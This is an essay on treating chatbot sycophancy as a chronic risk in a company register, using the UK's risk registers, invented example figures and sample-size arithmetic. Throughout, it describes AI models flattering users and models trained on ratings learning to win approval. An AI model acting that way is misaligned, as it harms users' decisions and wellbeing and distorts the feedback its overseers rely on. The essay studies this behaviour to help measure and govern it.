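After a fire, managers review how they rated the risk of fire. Sycophancy seldom causes an event that prompts such a review, so the risk register has to state in advance what the company will measure, which results will make it act and who has to respond. The British government had a similar problem with slow national risks and now keeps them on a separate list.

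### Britain's two lists

The UK's National Risk Register covers acute risks such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. Officials describe the worst plausible version of each risk and place it on a five-by-five matrix. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), they estimate the chance of a malicious act over two years and the chance of any other risk over five. An attack with a 3% chance over two years has about a 7% chance over five, which would put it one likelihood band higher.

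The matrix used to also include chronic risks. The 2020 edition, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reproduces, gave antimicrobial resistance the same impact level as surface-water flooding, roughly 41 to 200 deaths or £100 million to £1 billion in economic damage. The likelihood axis showed the chance of the scenario occurring within a year, which is hard to interpret for drug-resistant infections because they happen all the time.

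The Academy reviewed the government's method and noted that it is hard to define a worst-case scenario for a risk that isn't a discrete event. It recommended assessing chronic risks through "a separate but linked process". In August 2023 the government removed chronic risks from the register, as Owen (2023) reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*. AI was among the risks removed. The University of Sheffield, in *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register*, attributes the change to the Academy's recommendation.

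A public replacement, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, appeared almost two years later, in July 2025. It lists 26 risks under seven themes, from changes in terrorism to plant pests. Officials considered the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for systemic, lasting risks. Instead, they gathered evidence and had experts challenge it, used workshops and existing scenarios to explore how each risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks affect each other. A typical entry describes the current evidence, some vulnerabilities, measures already under way, the likely short-term direction and the longer-term uncertainties.

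The AI entry, under technology and cyber security, covers biased outputs, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and lost jobs, but not sycophancy. The entry on digital platforms comes closer, listing "human isolation and reduced social cohesion" among the possible long-term effects of rapid, unequal adoption of technology.

The *National Risk Register 2026*, which the government published on 14 July, separates acute risks from chronic ones. Defence Online lists new entries for cyber attacks on water and police systems, a "digital resilience failure" and interference in the democratic process, and reports that the government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies. AI is still classed as a chronic risk, but the government also monitors how it changes acute risks, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The people responsible for acute risks must now show, at every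 update, how chronic risks contribute to them.

### What a separate list gains and loses

A separate list suits sycophancy better than a matrix. An assessor can describe a trend, the evidence for it and several possible futures without inventing a probability that sycophancy will "occur". The *Chronic Risks Analysis* also includes an exercise in which a team combines several chronic risks in one scenario, traces the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond, and then decides what to change. A chatbot company could use this exercise to study flattery combined with growing loneliness, for example.

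The main drawback of listing chronic risks separately is that they can't be compared with the risks in the register. The register has 95 entries, counting linked scenarios, but nobody can use its matrix to tell whether a pound spent on one of them would do more good than a pound spent on a chronic risk. The required link between the two lists helps only where a chronic risk makes an emergency worse. Climate change, for example, makes floods worse, and the government's plans for flood and coastal defences include £4.2 billion over three years. Millions of slightly worse personal decisions may never contribute to an emergency, so the link would not bring them to anyone's attention.

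Ownership of slow harms can also be less definite. In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2025) assigns a lead department to plan for every risk in the classified assessment behind the register, and updates that assessment several times a year. But it generally deals with chronic risks through "strategic, operational or policy changes", and promised a new edition of the chronic risk list only by the end of the current Parliament. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register covering "the full spectrum" of AI risks to the UK.

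A new list doesn't guarantee money or action either. The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, from November 2026, concludes that most progress in central government has been in tools, frameworks and processes. Government bodies still vary greatly in how well they manage risks that cross organisational boundaries, and in how far they use risk management to make decisions. The report covers risk management in general, but chronic risks seem especially likely to end up with no department responsible for them.

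A company can avoid most of these losses by tracking sycophancy's trends and uncertainties on a separate page while keeping its yearly burden, with a range, in the main register in the same unit as every other risk. The people who set the budget can then still compare it with the other risks.

### What a developer can measure

The table lists five measurements that cover different stages between the model's answer and the harm in the user's life, because no single measurement covers them all.

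| Indicator | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy tests before release | Whether a new model flatters more than the old one on the same prompts | Test prompts differ from ordinary use |
| Rates in sampled conversations | How often real users get harmful answers | Raters make mistakes, and their standards can drift |
| Long-running comparison groups | Whether users of one version fare worse than users of another | They need very many users and a long time |
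| Follow-up surveys | What happened after the conversation | People who were harmed may not reply |
| Complaints and case reports | Grave harm to particular people | Few people report a harm they haven't noticed |

OpenAI has added to its published tests since the GPT-4o release. In October 2025, its *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, the company's October 2026 safety report on two newer models, has sections on a mental-health benchmark and on simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. Another section, next to the tests for made-up facts, covers cases that users had flagged, and it suggests a way to turn complaints about flattery into a test as well.

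Like the earlier tests, these can compare models but don't give a rate of harm. OpenAI also runs them without the product's additional safeguards. The company says it continues to monitor the same categories after launch, and a rate for ordinary use would have to come from that monitoring. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations shows that a developer can publish such rates, though its figures cover only one week and so don't show a trend.

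Measuring a trend also requires a test that stays the same. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI compares several successive models on difficult prompts, but cautions that these scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier reports because its policies, graders and data change. Retesting the older models, as OpenAI does for its comparison table, solves part of the problem. A company should also keep a fixed set of prompts, and a fixed sample of answers for checking the graders, so it can compare this year's model with one from three years ago.

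Developers can't assume that sycophancy will fade as models improve. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian outlet TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. By his account, nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew stronger, including sycophancy. OpenAI reported less sycophancy in GPT-5. Both findings could be right, since one company may reduce a weakness that is growing across the field.

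### Why small tests miss the harm

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model makes users more likely to show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show such signs in a given week, and this example uses that as the usual rate. The company gives one group of users the old model and another group the new one, and wants to detect a 10% relative rise, from 0.15% to 0.165%.

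A common shortcut for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ δ²,

where p is the usual rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 applies to a test with 80% power and 5% significance. Such a test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, and would give a false alarm one time in 20 if there were no difference. Here,

16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 ÷ 0.00015² ≈ 1,070,000 users in each group.

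A fuller formula, which allows for the higher rate in the second group, gives about 1.10 million. The next table applies the formula to other increases.

| Relative rise | Extra people per week among 100 million weekly users | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150,000 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 75,000 | 52,000 |
| 10% | 15,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5% | 7,500 | 4.3 million |
| 1% | 1,500 | 105 million |

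With 10,000 users in each group, the company would expect 15 cases in one and 16.5 in the other. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by five or six, which would hide the rise. A test of that size could therefore show no clear difference even if 15,000 more people were in trouble every week.

False alarms make a rise harder to detect. If a third of the flagged cases are mistakes, and the new model doesn't change their number, a 10% rise in real cases looks like a rise of 6.7%, and the company needs more than twice as many users to detect it. OpenAI's estimates are so sensitive to method that changing the method halfway through a trial could easily alter the count by more than the new model does. A more flattering model might also lead people to confide more, which would increase the recorded signs of distress even if people were no more distressed.

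Large companies are better placed than academic researchers to measure a slow harm. A service with 100 million users could put 1.1 million on its current model and 1.1 million on a less flattering one for a year, only 2.2% of its users in total. It would need to decide beforehand when to stop the trial if one group did worse. The trial would measure the difference between the effects of the two models, but not the effect of having a chatbot at all or of changes in social norms.

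A well-being survey needs fewer people to detect a moderate effect, because every answer provides some information. For an average difference of d standard deviations, the shortcut becomes n ≈ 16 ÷ d², so detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,400 people in each group. But the invented service's average user loses 0.0002 healthy life-years a year. If one standard deviation is worth a tenth of a life-year, as in the earlier illustration, that loss is 0.002 standard deviations, and the company would need four million completed surveys from each group to detect it.

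The model's answers are much easier to track than the damage they do. Rating about 81,000 conversations from each version would be enough to detect a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 2.2%. The company can therefore monitor this rate at every release and use larger, less frequent studies to estimate how much damage an answer does. But the rate could stay level while the damage per answer grows, for example because users start asking about more serious decisions.

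### Approval is a different quantity

User ratings are a poor substitute for tracking harm over time, even though they are easy to collect in large numbers within hours, because people rate an answer before they have lived with its consequences. A partner or colleague who is also harmed gives no rating, and users who leave after a bad experience stop contributing to the average. Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode, that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

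People tend to rate sycophantic answers more highly, so a rise in approval could mean that a model has become more useful or more flattering. Training on those ratings makes them even less informative, because the model learns to produce whatever earns a good rating. The register should still include approval as evidence of the comfort or usefulness that a change might take away. But approval should not offset a bad result on harm unless the company has shown that the two are connected.

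### Four rules for acting

After measuring the harm, the company has to decide which results require a response. Suppose use of the invented service grows by 30% a year, and the company's one update a year raises the share of harmful answers by 4% relative to the previous version. The average loss per answer stays at 0.0002 healthy life-years.

| Year | Advice conversations | Share of harmful answers | Life-years lost in the year | Total so far |
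|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 billion | 2.00% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 6.5 billion | 2.08% | 27,000 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 8.5 billion | 2.16% | 37,000 | 84,000 |
| 4 | 11.0 billion | 2.25% | 49,000 | 133,000 |

The next table applies four possible rules to these figures. The limits are invented.

| Rule | Limit | When the company has to act | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on yearly burden | 30,000 life-years | Year 3 | A new assumption can bring the estimate back under the limit |
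| Limit on worsening between releases | 5% relative rise in harmful answers | Never | Small rises add up |
| Cumulative budget | 60,000 life-years over four years | Year 3 | Staff may treat the budget as an allowance |
| Review when exposure doubles | 10 billion conversations a year | Year 4 | The rule ignores how harmful the answers are |

A ceiling on the yearly burden addresses the total harm directly, but it depends on the least certain figure in the register. The service's estimate ranged from 500 to 250,000 life-years, so people for and against acting can both cite it. The company could instead act when the chance of exceeding a limit is too high. In the earlier simulation, the loss had a 53% chance of exceeding 10,000 life-years, or 34% if the product causes between 10% and 100% of the loss. If the rule were to act at 25%, the company would act in both cases. The team should also recalculate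 old estimates whenever it changes an assumption, so that a new disability weight isn't mistaken for an improvement in the model.

A limit on how much more sycophantic a new model may be can be applied before release and relies on a figure the company can measure. But if the company compares each model only with the one before it, ten updates that each raise the share of sycophantic conversations by 4% will raise it by 48% without ever breaking a 5% limit. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline as well prevents this. The company needs about 315,000 rated conversations from each version to detect a 5% rise reliably. The limit also does nothing about a model that has always flattered people and isn't getting worse.

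A cumulative budget prevents a moderate harm from continuing indefinitely just because no single year looks alarming. In the example, the budget runs out about four months into the third year. The company has to decide in advance what it will do then, such as releasing only updates that reduce sycophancy. If it simply approves a new budget, the rule has achieved nothing. The word "budget" also unfortunately suggests that the company is entitled to cause that much harm to people. A company could reduce this problem by treating the figure as the latest point for a decision, and by investigating every death or breakdown however much of the budget remains.

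A doubling of exposure is the easiest condition to check because the company only has to count conversations. The rule works even when nobody knows how much harm an answer does, and it follows the Royal Academy of Engineering's advice to review risks according to need instead of at fixed intervals. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly chatbot use in the United States grew about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025, so this rule would have required two reviews in two years. But total use can stay the same while becoming concentrated among fewer people. If harm begins only after several bad answers, that shift can multiply the loss more than tenfold, as the earlier dose–response example showed. The company should therefore also start a review when conversations among its heaviest users double.

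The rules work best together because different changes trigger them. Suppose a faulty update triples the share of harmful answers to 6% for five days. The extra loss is about 550 life-years, as much as the service's ordinary sycophancy causes in ten days. Only the limit on worsening would stop that update, whereas in the four-year example every rule except that one applies at some point.

### What each measure buys

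The next table compares three measures the company could take once it has decided to act, with invented yearly costs for the invented service. As in the earlier example, the less flattering model halves the harm from sycophancy but also reduces comfort by a fifth. Better answers to users in crisis prevent a fifth of the serious harm.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented, in life-years | Comfort lost, in life-years | Net gain per $1 million | Colour on the original grid |
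|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less flattering model | $10 million | 10,000 | 2,000 | 800 | Stays red |
| Better answers to users in crisis | $4 million | 1,000 | 0 | 250 | Stays red |
| Cut the incident's yearly chance from 3% to 0.1% | $2 million | 145 | 0 | 73 | Amber to green |

The matrix colours assume that the team rates the whole service over a year. Per dollar, using the less flattering model brings about 11 times as much benefit as preventing the incident, but only preventing the incident changes a colour.

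That advantage depends on the estimate of the burden. If the comfort lost stays at 2,000 life-years, the less flattering model beats preventing the incident only when sycophancy causes a loss of more than about 5,500 life-years a year. Under the assumptions of the earlier simulation, the chance of a loss that large is about 70% if the product causes the whole loss, and about 50% if it causes 10–100%. The average gain still favours the less flattering model in both cases, because some of the possible losses are very large. But with odds this close, the company has good reason to pay for a trial to measure the loss per answer before committing to spend $10 million every year.

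The choice can depend on who benefits as well as on the average. People who give priority to the worst-off may prefer to improve the answers to users in crisis, even if each dollar does less good there. The company can show them how much overall benefit they would give up, which it can't do with a matrix's colours.

### Who should own the line

The product team seems the natural owner of the risk because it understands the model and can change it, but it may also gain from sycophancy. If managers judge the team by how often people return, reducing flattery could count against it, and as owner it would set the limits and choose the tests for its own work. A safety team has less of a conflict of interest, but it may have no power over the release schedule and no budget for retraining.

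A company can have its product team carry out the changes and a separate team sample conversations, run the comparison groups and report the results. A senior executive whose pay does not depend on engagement is accountable for the risk's entry in the register and can delay a release. In the invented register, that executive is the chief risk officer, and the heads of model behaviour and user safety are responsible for the measures. The officer would also need a budget, given the National Audit Office's findings on frameworks that do not affect how organisations allocate resources.

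Outsiders should also be able to challenge the estimates. The British government uses eight standing panels of experts, each with an independent chair, to question its assessments of acute risks. A chatbot company could ask a similar panel to review its definition of a harmful answer and any change to the limits. Outside researchers need to know when a model changes, or they can't connect a rise in complaints with a particular version. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

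Each rule in the register should name the person who has to respond, the deadline, and the default action if they miss it. If a new model breaches the limit on worsening, the default could be to keep the old model in use. The chief risk officer may still approve the release, for example because the new model fixes a serious security flaw, but has to record the reason and a date for checking whether the exception was justified.
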